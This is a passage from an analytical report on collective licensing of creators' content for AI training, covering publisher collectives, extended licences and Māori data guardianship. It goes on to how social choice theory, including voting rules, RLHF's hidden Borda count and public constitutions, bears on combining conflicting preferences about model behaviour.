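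In November 2026 the collective took its new name and announced Yahoo as its first customer. It then had more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to the press release quoted in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). Yahoo pays one fee for access to the collective's content. The fee is secret but depends on revenue, so a small company would pay little at first (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). The collective divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content an answer uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. In an example quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), a publisher whose article was used only to check a fact may earn less than one whose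 detailed election results appear with its name.

Yahoo's signature shows that a company will pay for a blanket licence of this kind. But Yahoo helped develop the RSL standard and is one of the publishers the collective represents, so its signature is weaker evidence that an outsider would pay. The sums may also be small. Each million dollars in fees, divided equally among 3,000 members, would give each about $333 before costs. In a report released on the day of the announcement, Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. That figure comes from an economic model, and in April Boyden said that most publishers' compensation was "effectively zero".

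SPUR, the coalition whose technical lead objected to the shared training token, gained more than 40 members in October 2026, including the New York Times and the Economist. It is writing a licensing framework, but its members can make their own deals, and no developer has to accept the framework's terms. Common terms could still help a small publisher, which would at least know what a reasonable contract looks like.

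Danish publishers have gone furthest in acting together. Since 2021, the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO) has represented almost the entire industry, including the public broadcaster. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, reports that the DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the excerpts they show in results. The DPCMO has also licensed content to ProRata, an AI company that shares half of its advertising revenue with the publishers whose work it uses. Karen Rønde, the DPCMO's chief executive, says OpenAI has refused to pay, and in February 2026 the DPCMO announced a lawsuit against the company.

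This is the best real test of the square-root example, and the result is discouraging. The group controls nearly all Danish news, but the example depends on its share of the developer's data. Danish news is a tiny part of what a large model learns from, and OpenAI had already collected much of it. The publishers have still gained something by staying together. OpenAI usually signs with one large publisher per country, and no Danish publisher has made a separate deal. The group can also pay for a lawsuit that a local newspaper could not afford.

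The OpenMined and RadicalxChange foundations have built a prototype that would make such a group harder to bypass. A newspaper installs free software that connects its articles to a secure access point, which a trade association or other representative manages. Developers would then get access to many newspapers' work in one place under one set of terms, while each newspaper kept control of its own content. MyData's *Saving Journalism with Sectoral Data Bargaining* (2025), written by RadicalxChange staff, compares this to trade unionism and warns that most companies offering similar services take a large cut and may sell themselves to a bigger firm. It names no AI developer that has agreed to buy through the prototype.

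Collecting societies have experience with group licensing, since they already license music to radio stations and photocopying to schools. The Copyright Licensing Agency is preparing a licence for training, fine-tuning and retrieval with two societies, one for publishers and one for authors. It first planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the date to 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* cites a finding from EU governments that such licences remain rare in Europe. It argues that the societies lack bargaining power because large developers can go directly to large suppliers. Collecting societies can still sue, and Germany's GEMA, which represents songwriters, won a ruling against OpenAI in Munich that a model's memorised lyrics can infringe copyright.

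A union contract can bind far more companies at once. The Writers Guild of America negotiates one agreement with an association that represents more than 350 film and television producers. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the producers agreed to disclose any AI-generated material they give writers and not to require writers to use AI software. They also agreed that AI output would not count as source material, which protects writers' credit and pay. The agreement sets a minimum, and successful writers can still negotiate more.

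The guild had this power because the studios needed new scripts and the writers could stop delivering them. The contract reserved the guild's right to argue that training on members' scripts was unlawful, but it did not ban such training. Amazon and Apple belong to the producers' association and also develop AI models, but the contract governs them only as employers of writers. Most AI developers employ no screenwriters and no association bargains for them, so a union would have to persuade each one separately. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has done this with a few small companies that make synthetic voices, such as Replica Studios.

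A group can obtain more by bargaining than by signalling its preferences, but from fewer companies. Four of the largest developers agreed to read the shared training token in robots.txt, while the largest licensing collective has one customer. A developer loses some data if it honours a refusal, but accepting a licence means paying and may appear to concede that it needed permission all along.

### Whom does a website speak for?

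Reddit and Wikipedia appear in lists of RSL's members, but their users wrote almost everything on their sites. A preference in robots.txt expresses the wishes of whoever controls the server, who can offer the whole site with one "License" line. Reddit's terms of use let it license its users' posts, so the company can sell access without asking or paying them. Wikipedia's volunteers keep their copyright and publish under a licence that already lets anyone reuse the text with credit. A collective of 3,000 brands may represent millions of writers or none, depending on each site's contracts with them.

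The illustrator has the same problem with the magazine that commissioned one of her drawings. If the magazine joins a collective, the collective's licence may cover the drawing, and the magazine will receive any money. The magazine's right to offer the drawing depends on a contract that crawlers cannot read. The British licence handles this better because both authors' and publishers' societies take part. A freelancer still has to trust them to divide the fee fairly.

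A collective could ask each member to confirm that it holds the necessary rights and to say what share its contributors will get. Developers would have a reason to insist on the confirmation, since a licence from someone who doesn't own the work offers little protection, but they have no similar reason to care about the contributors' share.

### Licences that cover non-members

Opt-in membership gives an organisation a clear mandate, because the illustrator has signed a form that lets it speak for her. But the organisation represents only people who have heard of it and found time to join. Wolters Kluwer points out that small, independent creators are the least likely to join, although they are among those AI threatens most. The developer therefore gets an incomplete catalogue, and anyone outside it can still sue.

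Sweden met this difficulty in the early 1960s, when users of copyrighted works already had agreements with collecting societies but owed nothing clear to authors outside them. Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training* (2024) calls this the "outsider problem". The solution was an extended collective licence:

1. An organisation that represents many of the rightsholders in a field negotiates a licence with a user.
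2. The law extends the licence to rightsholders in that field who are not members.
3. The organisation sets aside payment for them on the same terms.
4. Anyone who objects can opt out.

Norway's National Library uses such a licence to put in-copyright books online for readers in the country without finding every author. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to adopt similar schemes where getting individual permission would be impractical. The organisation granting the licence must be representative, treat members and non-members equally, publicise the licence and let rightsholders opt out easily at any time.

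In the square-root example, an opt-in group with 20% of the creators could withhold data worth 10.6 to the developer. If the law extended the group's mandate to everyone and 5% opted out, it would speak for the other 95%, whose data are worth 77.6. The group could refuse a poor offer on behalf of people who had never heard of it. But an extended licence adds little leverage where an exception already permits training, because the developer can refuse the group's terms and train without a licence.

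Such a scheme would be better for creators who do nothing than Europe's present opt-out rule, which pays them nothing, but those who want to refuse would have one more opt-out to find. Spain's government proposed an extended licence for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it about two months later, after many creators objected. Their objection is understandable, since a person who regards AI training as theft is unlikely to want a collecting society to sell her work at a price she never saw.

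A statutory licence would go further. The law would permit training in return for a payment, which would solve the problem of coverage but leave rights holders unable to refuse. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a broad version would satisfy international copyright treaties, which limit exceptions to "certain special cases".

A class action in an American court can bind people who never joined the suit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated copies. Authors in the class did not have to organise first, and those who disliked the terms could opt out. But the settlement dealt with past copying and gave authors no say over what the company would train on next.

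### Data that concern a whole community

All of these mandates depend on each item having an owner who can say yes or no, but a language has no such owner. A Māori speaker can record her own voice, but with enough recordings a company could sell language services to her whole people, or teach learners a version of the language that Māori elders would reject.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, faced this problem when it wanted software to transcribe its radio archive. In 2018 it asked the community for help, and some 2,500 people read sentences aloud, recording more than 300 hours of speech in about ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recognition system that reached 92% accuracy.

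Te Hiku holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, instead of publishing them as open data. The licence treats Te Hiku as the data's caretaker, not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the recordings must ask, and their project must benefit Māori. When a foreign language company offered to pay individual speakers for recordings, Te Hiku publicly opposed the plan.

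The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, express the same approach in general terms:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data. Te Hiku's system serves the speakers who trained it.
- Authority to control: they should govern the data themselves. Requests go to Te Hiku, not to a foreign platform.
- Responsibility: those who use the data must show how they support the people concerned, for example by strengthening their language.
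- Ethics: the rights and wellbeing of the people should come first at every stage, including uses that nobody foresaw when the recordings were made.

The principles are not law, and they don't stop a developer from getting data elsewhere. OpenAI's paper on its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, lists 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, collected from the web. Te Hiku criticised this as a new form of colonisation. Its refusal kept one carefully made collection out of other companies' models, but not the language itself. Te Hiku gained a better system of its own and the ability to choose its partners, which may be worth more to a small community than a share of a large company's licence fees.

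Te Hiku's connection to the tribes of its region and its decades of work in the language give it a strong claim to speak for the people who made the recordings, but they don't make it the representative of every Māori speaker. A community elsewhere in New Zealand might prefer to share its own recordings more widely. A developer that wanted permission for the whole language would have to deal with several bodies, which might disagree.

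### Cartels, large members and dissenters

Economists have good reason to distrust sellers who set prices together. A powerful collective could charge so much that only the richest developers could pay, which would increase the concentration it was meant to resist. Several collectives could be worse than one because their demands add up. If news publishers, book authors and musicians each demanded 35% of a developer's revenue, the developer would owe 105%. Vincent and colleagues concede only in a footnote that collective action could create a harmful "labor cartel".

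American music licensing suggests a way to limit the danger. ASCAP and BMI, which license songs for public performance, have operated for decades under court orders that forbid them to demand exclusive rights from songwriters. The two organisations must offer a licence to anyone who asks, and a federal court sets the fee if the parties can't agree. A similar rule for AI would protect small developers from a cartel. It would also take away the group's power to refuse, so it is a better fit for creators who want payment than for those who want to be left out. A safe harbour could instead let groups bargain jointly over payment and leave each member free to refuse any use.

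Large members may also run a collective for their own benefit. A newspaper with millions of articles can leave and negotiate alone, and it could use that leverage to press for a payment formula that rewards famous names. Payment according to use already sends most of the money to the largest publishers, which is fair if their work is used most, but leaves little for anyone else. Equal votes would help small members but might drive the large ones out. Publishing the formula and each group's share of the payments would at least let small members judge whether to stay.

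The hardest objection is that a group may speak for people who disagree with it. A union contract covers the minority who voted against it, and an extended licence covers people who don't know it exists. Vincent and colleagues say little about how an intermediary should treat such members. When the group has agreed to a use, an easy right to leave answers much of the objection, because one illustrator can withdraw her drawings and the licence still works for everyone else.

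Leaving is more complicated when the group has refused and one member wants to say yes. If the illustrator licenses her own drawings against her guild's advice, she weakens its bargaining position slightly but reveals nothing about other artists. If someone publishes her genome, she also reveals something about her siblings, who may have refused. A recording of a ceremony may involve everyone who took part. The more a person's permission exposes others, the stronger the case for requiring the group's consent too.

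## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

An illustrator who dislikes her guild's terms for members' drawings can often leave the guild, but nobody can opt out of a decision about how AI models behave towards everyone. Suppose she thinks that no model should imitate a living artist, while her neighbour asks a model for a birthday card in the style of a favourite living cartoonist. Whether or not the model draws the card, it will go against one of their wishes, however clearly both have stated them.

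Personal settings resolve some disagreements. If one person wants blunt criticism and another wants it gentle, a chatbot can give each what they ask for. But the illustrator objects to what a model does for other people, so a developer that leaves imitation to each user's settings has decided in the neighbour's favour.

### Three aims for a model that serves everyone

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three aims that researchers still use. Suppose people are asked in a survey whether AI may imitate a living artist's style, and 50% say no, 30% say only with the artist's consent and 20% say yes.

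| Aim | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present the range of reasonable answers | "Many people say no, because imitations can cost the artist work. Others would allow it with consent, and some think a style belongs to nobody." |
| Steerable pluralism | Answer faithfully from a viewpoint that someone has chosen | When a user asks for an illustrators' guild's view: "No, unless the artist has agreed." |
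| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a chosen population does | Over 100 short answers, about 50 are "no", 30 are "with consent" and 20 are "yes" |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. It suits requests for advice, because the neighbour can weigh the arguments herself. Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population, for example to pilot a survey. It would work poorly for an image generator, because the generator might refuse to draw the neighbour's card four times and then draw it on the fifth.

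All three aims require someone to make an important choice. A developer that presents the reasonable answers has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a broad list can give a fringe view as much space as a common one. If users can choose a viewpoint, the developer has to decide which viewpoints to offer, and the model may stereotype the people who hold them. If the model is meant to match a population, someone has to choose which one, and the model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people in that population hold it.

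Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training makes a model's answers less representative of a population. Two years later, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works on the subject. Only 29 specified both an aim and a real group of people whose views defined success. Most of the 29 concerned steerable or distributional pluralism. Four tested Overton pluralism, and none compared a model's answers with the views of a particular country or subgroup.

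Wu and Bodhwani also show how a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting every group in it. Suppose there are equal numbers of illustrators and card buyers, and 20% of illustrators but 80% of card buyers would allow imitation. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that 50% of the whole population would allow it.

Steering is just as easy to misjudge. A model that changes its answer when a user asks for an illustrator's view may only be producing a caricature, so researchers need to compare the answer with what illustrators think. Even correct answers can mislead researchers about how a model decides. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched that of the organisation they were meant to represent.

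Researchers have made some progress on Overton pluralism. An earlier system used one model to merge the answers of several others, each representing a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give the range of answers directly. But even a model that describes the disagreement over imitation perfectly still needs a rule for deciding whether to draw the card.

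### Nine people and three winners

An aggregation rule turns several people's preferences into one decision. Suppose nine people must choose one of three policies for image generators:

- A: imitate any artist the user names;
- B: imitate living artists only with their consent;
- C: never imitate living artists.

Four people rank A over B over C. Three, including the illustrator, rank C over B over A. The other two rank B over C over A.

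| Aggregation rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count first choices | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Drop the policy with the fewest first choices, then vote again | 4 | dropped | 5 | C |
| Give 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Compare each pair and count the rivals beaten | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

B earns one point from each of seven people and two points from each of the other two, for a total of 11. It also wins head-to-head votes against A, five to four, and C, six to three. If only first choices count, the group adopts A, which five of the nine people rank last.

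Each of the three policies can win under some familiar rule, so anyone who picks the rule after seeing the rankings can also pick the winner. This is true even though B looks like the best compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

### What voting rules can't guarantee

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this difficulty has no complete solution. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

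- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group;
- the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no one person's ranking always decides the result.

The points rule breaks the second condition. A and C tie with 8 points each, but without B, C beats A by five votes to four, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C.

Comparing each pair by majority vote meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as more people judge a model's answers. That can't be true in every case, because with three options and rankings drawn at random, even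 a very large group has only about a 9% chance of a cycle. The result presumably depends on there being many possible answers.

The nine people can still settle on B despite Arrow's theorem. But any rule will violate at least one of the theorem's conditions for some set of rankings, so its designers have to decide which condition to relax. For model behaviour, independence of irrelevant alternatives is probably the easiest to give up, because it seems reasonable for a group's choice between two extreme policies to depend on whether a popular compromise is available.

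Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem in the 1970s. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, a rule that picks a single winner without using chance must either always follow one person or sometimes reward somebody for misreporting their preferences. For example, when only first choices count, the two people who like B best can see that B will lose. If they vote for C, it beats A by five to four, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

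The points rule has the same weakness. Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two pretend to like A least, A falls to 6 points and B wins, although a majority put A first. This tactic requires some knowledge of how others will vote, which a single user rarely has. A trade association that can instruct thousands of members is better placed to use it.

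A narrower question can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose five people set a model's bluntness on a scale from 0 to 10, and each is happier the closer the setting is to their ideal. Their ideals are 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9. If the model uses the average, 5.4, the person who wants 2 can lower it to 5 by answering 0. If it uses the middle value, 6, that person can't bring it closer to 2.

A random dictatorship also removes the incentive to lie about one's preferences, because it picks one person at random and follows theirs. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that both this method and voting separately on each choice a model faces resist misreporting and respect unanimous wishes. The proofs assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features of the model's behaviour. But a random dictatorship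 can make a compromise unlikely. Among the nine people, it would adopt A with probability 4/9, C with probability 3/9 and the compromise, B, with probability only 2/9.

### The vote hidden in training

Developers that never hold a vote still use an aggregation rule. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People called annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
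2. The developer pools their choices and trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score, to predict them.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

If two answers have scores *r* and *s*, the reward model usually estimates the chance that an annotator prefers the first as

1 / (1 + *e*^(*s* − *r*)).

Each answer has the same score for every annotator, so the method treats disagreement as random error about a preference they all share.

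Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure ranks answers by Borda count, another name for the points rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals the rate at which annotators preferred it. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates.

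If the annotators shared the nine people's views, they would prefer B to A in 5/9 of comparisons and B to C in 6/9, an average of 61%. A and C would each average 44%. These averages are the earlier points totals divided by 18, the most that any option could earn. The best-fitting scores are 0 for A and C and about 0.45 for B, so the developer would train the model towards B without knowing that this method amounts to a vote by points.

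Many developers first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. This changes the voting rule, though it looks like routine data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, so C would move above A instead of tying with it.

Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, so it is a reasonable choice when a model needs a compromise. Critics usually say it produces bland answers and passes over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

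Pooling people's comparisons of answers also ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for students with low incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If the information lowered satisfaction by 1 unit for 80% of users and raised it by 20 units for the other 20%, including it would raise average satisfaction by 3.2 units (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), but answers that included it would lose 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no fixed procedure can always rank answers by average satisfaction from pooled comparisons alone.

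*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large this loss can be. The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. When β is large, the best possible average satisfaction can be about β times what RLHF achieves, or more. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), keeps this ratio to about β/2 at worst, and no method can guarantee a lower one if each person makes only one comparison. RLHF does far worse if the developer also limits how much training may change the model, as developers normally do.

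NLHF uses head-to-head votes rather than scores, and looks for a mix of answers that no other answer would beat on average. For the nine people, that mix is B alone, while in the three-person cycle the model would give each answer a third of the time. The figures describe worst cases, so they are a good reason to test NLHF, but they don't show that every RLHF model has served its users badly. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that neither method ensures that groups have influence in proportion to their size.

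Near-duplicates can also change the result, and a language model often produces many versions of the same answer. Suppose the nine-person vote also includes a paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below the original, and the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A now gets 17 points, B 16, C 13 and the paraphrase 8, so A wins because the paraphrase was added. Researchers have shown that giving less weight to comparisons among similar answers can fix this, but a developer has to notice the problem first.

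The link to Borda count assumes that every answer can have its own score. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves one score may worsen another. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study models that learn from a set of principles and treat each principle as a voter. They show that a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score, which violates even unanimity. The more flexible reward models they studied can have the same fault. Spreading comparisons evenly over all the ways answers can differ would prevent it, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove this only for a simple reward model and idealised data.

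Annotators can also manipulate the outcome. An annotator who wants B to win can mark A as worse than an answer she considers terrible, as the two voters did in the five-person example. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examined two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences and found that annotators can benefit from misreporting their preferences under either one. With one of the methods, a single dishonest annotator could make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

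Developers can at least find out where annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested these models on data in which some comparisons judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on this data scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot. Using a score from the low end of each range, which marks down disputed answers, reduced this to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

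### When one refusal should decide

The draft standard for web signals combines preferences without points or scores. By default, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions. A party can't gain by misstating its preference, because there are only two outcomes and a false answer can only make the unwanted one more likely.

However, a veto becomes very restrictive as the number of parties grows. If 20 independent parties each allow a use with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them allow it is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

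| Parties with a veto | Chance that the use is allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Real parties often think alike, which makes the result less extreme. If all 20 always gave the same answer, the chance would stay at 95%.

A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by dividing up the decision. Suppose 20 illustrators each contribute a drawing to an anthology, and one refuses permission. A single signal for the whole file would block all 20 drawings, but if each drawing had its own signal, the developer could still use the other 19.

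People should have a veto over the use of their own data. Other travellers shouldn't be able to outvote the illustrator on who may keep her passport number, and her refusal barely affects them. The same is true of training on a drawing that she alone owns.

A veto is a poor way to decide how a model behaves towards everyone. Refusing isn't a neutral default, because it leaves some people without help they wanted. If each of a million users could forbid a chatbot to discuss a subject, the chatbot could hardly mention religion or contraception.

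A proportional veto is a middle course that gives larger groups more power to block an option. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for choosing statements that a divided public can accept. Roughly, a group with 30% of the people can block an option if its members all prefer the same 70% of the options to it.

In the nine-person example, each policy is a third of the options. The five people who rank A last are 56% of the group, so they can block A if they all prefer more than 44% of the options to it. They do, because B and C make up 67%. The four who rank C last can block C in the same way. Nobody can block B, because nobody ranks more than one policy above it. The illustrator can't impose C, but she and those who agree with her can prevent A.

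### Giving the public a vote

A voting rule also needs voters. In RLHF these are mostly paid annotators, who may have little in common with the people a model affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose a much broader electorate. They describe an AI system as a function

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

where *X* is the user's input, *Y* is the output, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are what *n* stakeholders say they want from the output. The stakeholders are everyone the system affects, including the public. The company that controls the system isn't one of them, because it already decides how *f* works.

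A stakeholder can state a preference in a single sentence, as long as software can work out from it which of two outputs the stakeholder would prefer. One example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want it to feature their own agenda prominently. When a student asks what to study if she likes video games, the chatbot lists the top three computer science degrees in the country.

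The model makes it possible to test whether such a system takes its stakeholders seriously:

- Participation: a tester runs the system with and without one stakeholder's preferences, and counts how often that stakeholder would have done better to say nothing.
- Unanimity: the tester counts how often every stakeholder prefers the output that the system gives when it ignores them all.
- Fairness over time: the tester checks whether the system repeatedly leaves out a university that offers suitable courses.

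Equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everybody treats them all equally.

Bachmann and colleagues also look for points during development at which people could have a say.

| Stage | What people could decide | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to build | The standards a system must meet before release | Elect a set of measures and take the median of the proposed thresholds |
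| Training data | The mix of sources, and what to exclude | Divide the dataset according to people's preferences |
| Labelling | How to treat annotators' disagreements | Vote on each label, or keep the spread of opinions |
| Design and training goals | The balance between accuracy, energy use and ease of explanation | Choose among designs that can do the job |
| Fine-tuning | The principles the model should follow | Elect a set of principles, as members elect a committee |
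| Operation | The sources and principles that guide answers | Apply principles that people have agreed in advance |

A vote on training data would give the illustrator more power than any opt-out does. She can already refuse training on her own drawings, but with a vote she could also help decide whether image generators should learn from living artists' work at all. Because she could lose that vote, it should supplement her right to refuse, not replace it.

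The proposal leaves open the hardest political questions, which are who the stakeholders are for a given system and how much weight each should have. In the university example, the eight institutions could outvote the authorities and the parents, and the students are not among the stakeholders. Nobody has yet built benchmarks for the tests. Most people would also need help to form a view on technical choices, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest deliberative councils or expert organisations that represent the public. This raises the same doubts about mandates as collective bargaining. Some developers have consulted the public on principles, but the proposed model gives a company no reason to follow the result.

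*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding a vote each time a system makes a recommendation. In its tourism example, separate AI agents represent the traveller, local businesses and third parties such as residents who want less tourism. Each agent ranks the possible recommendations, and a rule such as Borda count combines the rankings. The proposal has no results so far. The illustrator might well object that a hotel shouldn't get a vote on a search she asked her assistant to run, although the system would at least measure each party's influence on the result.

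Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should do the counting. Hosseini and colleagues asked language models to find outcomes that satisfied a group's preferences under given conditions. The models often failed to notice when no such outcome existed. When they were allowed to report this, they also began to declare solvable cases impossible.

### Options that nobody has listed

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of answers. A fixed list may leave out the best option. For example, most of the nine people might prefer a fourth policy, under which a model may imitate artists who have consented and users pay those artists a fee, but a vote among A, B and C could not reveal this. Halpern and colleagues add that people can judge only a tiny sample of possible answers, so a developer has to guess how they would judge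 the rest.

One reply is to let a language model write new candidates and predict what people would think of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats every possible statement as a candidate. Its method summarised the views of 100 representative US residents on abortion policy in five statements, and 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. That is an impressive result for describing a disagreement, but an image generator needs a single policy, and five statements can contradict one another.

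The proportional veto can choose one statement from an unlimited supply. Chooi and colleagues draw statements at random from a source such as a language model and ask a sample of people which they like least. The number of statements they need depends on how much error they tolerate, not on how many statements are possible. Halving the error takes about four times as many statements.

The proportional veto is meant to improve on the Habermas Machine, an AI tool that drafts statements for a group and selects one by a rule that favours majorities. Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements, which people regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Habermas Machine's rule selects it, whereas a proportional veto lets the minority block it. The method has so far been tested only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary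 people. It also gives power to whoever chooses the source of the statements, since a group's ability to block one depends on what else the source produces.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model by its effects on people's welfare and search the whole range of effects a model could have, rather than a list. A developer could maximize average welfare while ensuring that no group, such as working illustrators, loses more than a fixed amount. This suits the dispute over imitation better than a simple majority vote, because it can account for how much a decision hurts the people who lose. It requires good estimates of what each person cares about and how much, but people may exaggerate if they know how the developer will use their answers. Somebody also has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

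## Should preferences be combined once for all developers or by each one separately?

Suppose the nine people who disagreed about imitation use image generators from two different developers, and each developer consults only its own customers. The four who want a model to imitate any artist (policy A) use the first developer's generator, and the other five use the second's. All of the first developer's customers prefer A, so it adopts A. Among the second developer's customers, a ban on imitating living artists (C) beats imitation with consent (B) by three votes to two, so that developer adopts C. Neither developer adopts B, even though B wins when all nine vote together.

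Seven of the nine people nonetheless get their favourite policy from their own service, and the other two get their second choice. If both developers adopted B, only two people would get their favourite. The table gives each person two points for a first choice and one for a second.

| What people care about | One developer adopts A, the other C | Both adopt B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the service they use | 16 points | 11 points |
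| What any service will do | 8 points | 11 points |

In the second row, one permissive service counts as enough to bring about policy A for everybody. The illustrator's own image generator refuses to imitate her, but that hardly helps her if anyone else can use the other one to do so.

Having each developer combine preferences separately therefore suits choices that affect only the user, such as how bluntly a chatbot criticises an essay, but fails for choices that affect other people. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about institutions in general. A trading bot that technically complies with financial regulations but exploits gaps in them may serve its owner perfectly and still harm everyone else in the market.

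The two developers went wrong partly because people with different opinions had become customers of different developers. If each developer had consulted a representative sample of the public and compared the policies in pairs, both would probably have chosen B without coordinating.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a set of written principles for their behaviour. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that runs public consultations on AI, to produce an alternative constitution from the views of 1,002 American adults. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

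1. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own.
2. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant, offensive and unclear statements, which left 275.
3. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
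4. The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into principles and trained a model on them.

The multiplication in the third step protects the smaller group. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of that group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, 86% of all participants support it, but it scores 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group supports has the same overall support and scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would be included.

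This method finds principles that both groups like, but it can't settle disputes between the groups. If they had split over imitating living artists, every statement on the subject would have scored badly, and the constitution would have given the model no guidance.

The researchers also made choices that shaped the result. They wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare the two resulting models, but it meant that the number of ideas in a company document determined how many of the public's ideas were included. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

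The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories than the one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a request positively than to refuse it. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed its principles, so the results show that public input changed the model but not how faithfully the model reflected that input. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, when it trained Claude 3.

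Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026 with a much longer document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. The reviewers included experts in law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. A Lawfare analysis left open whether outsiders would ever have real authority to amend the constitution.

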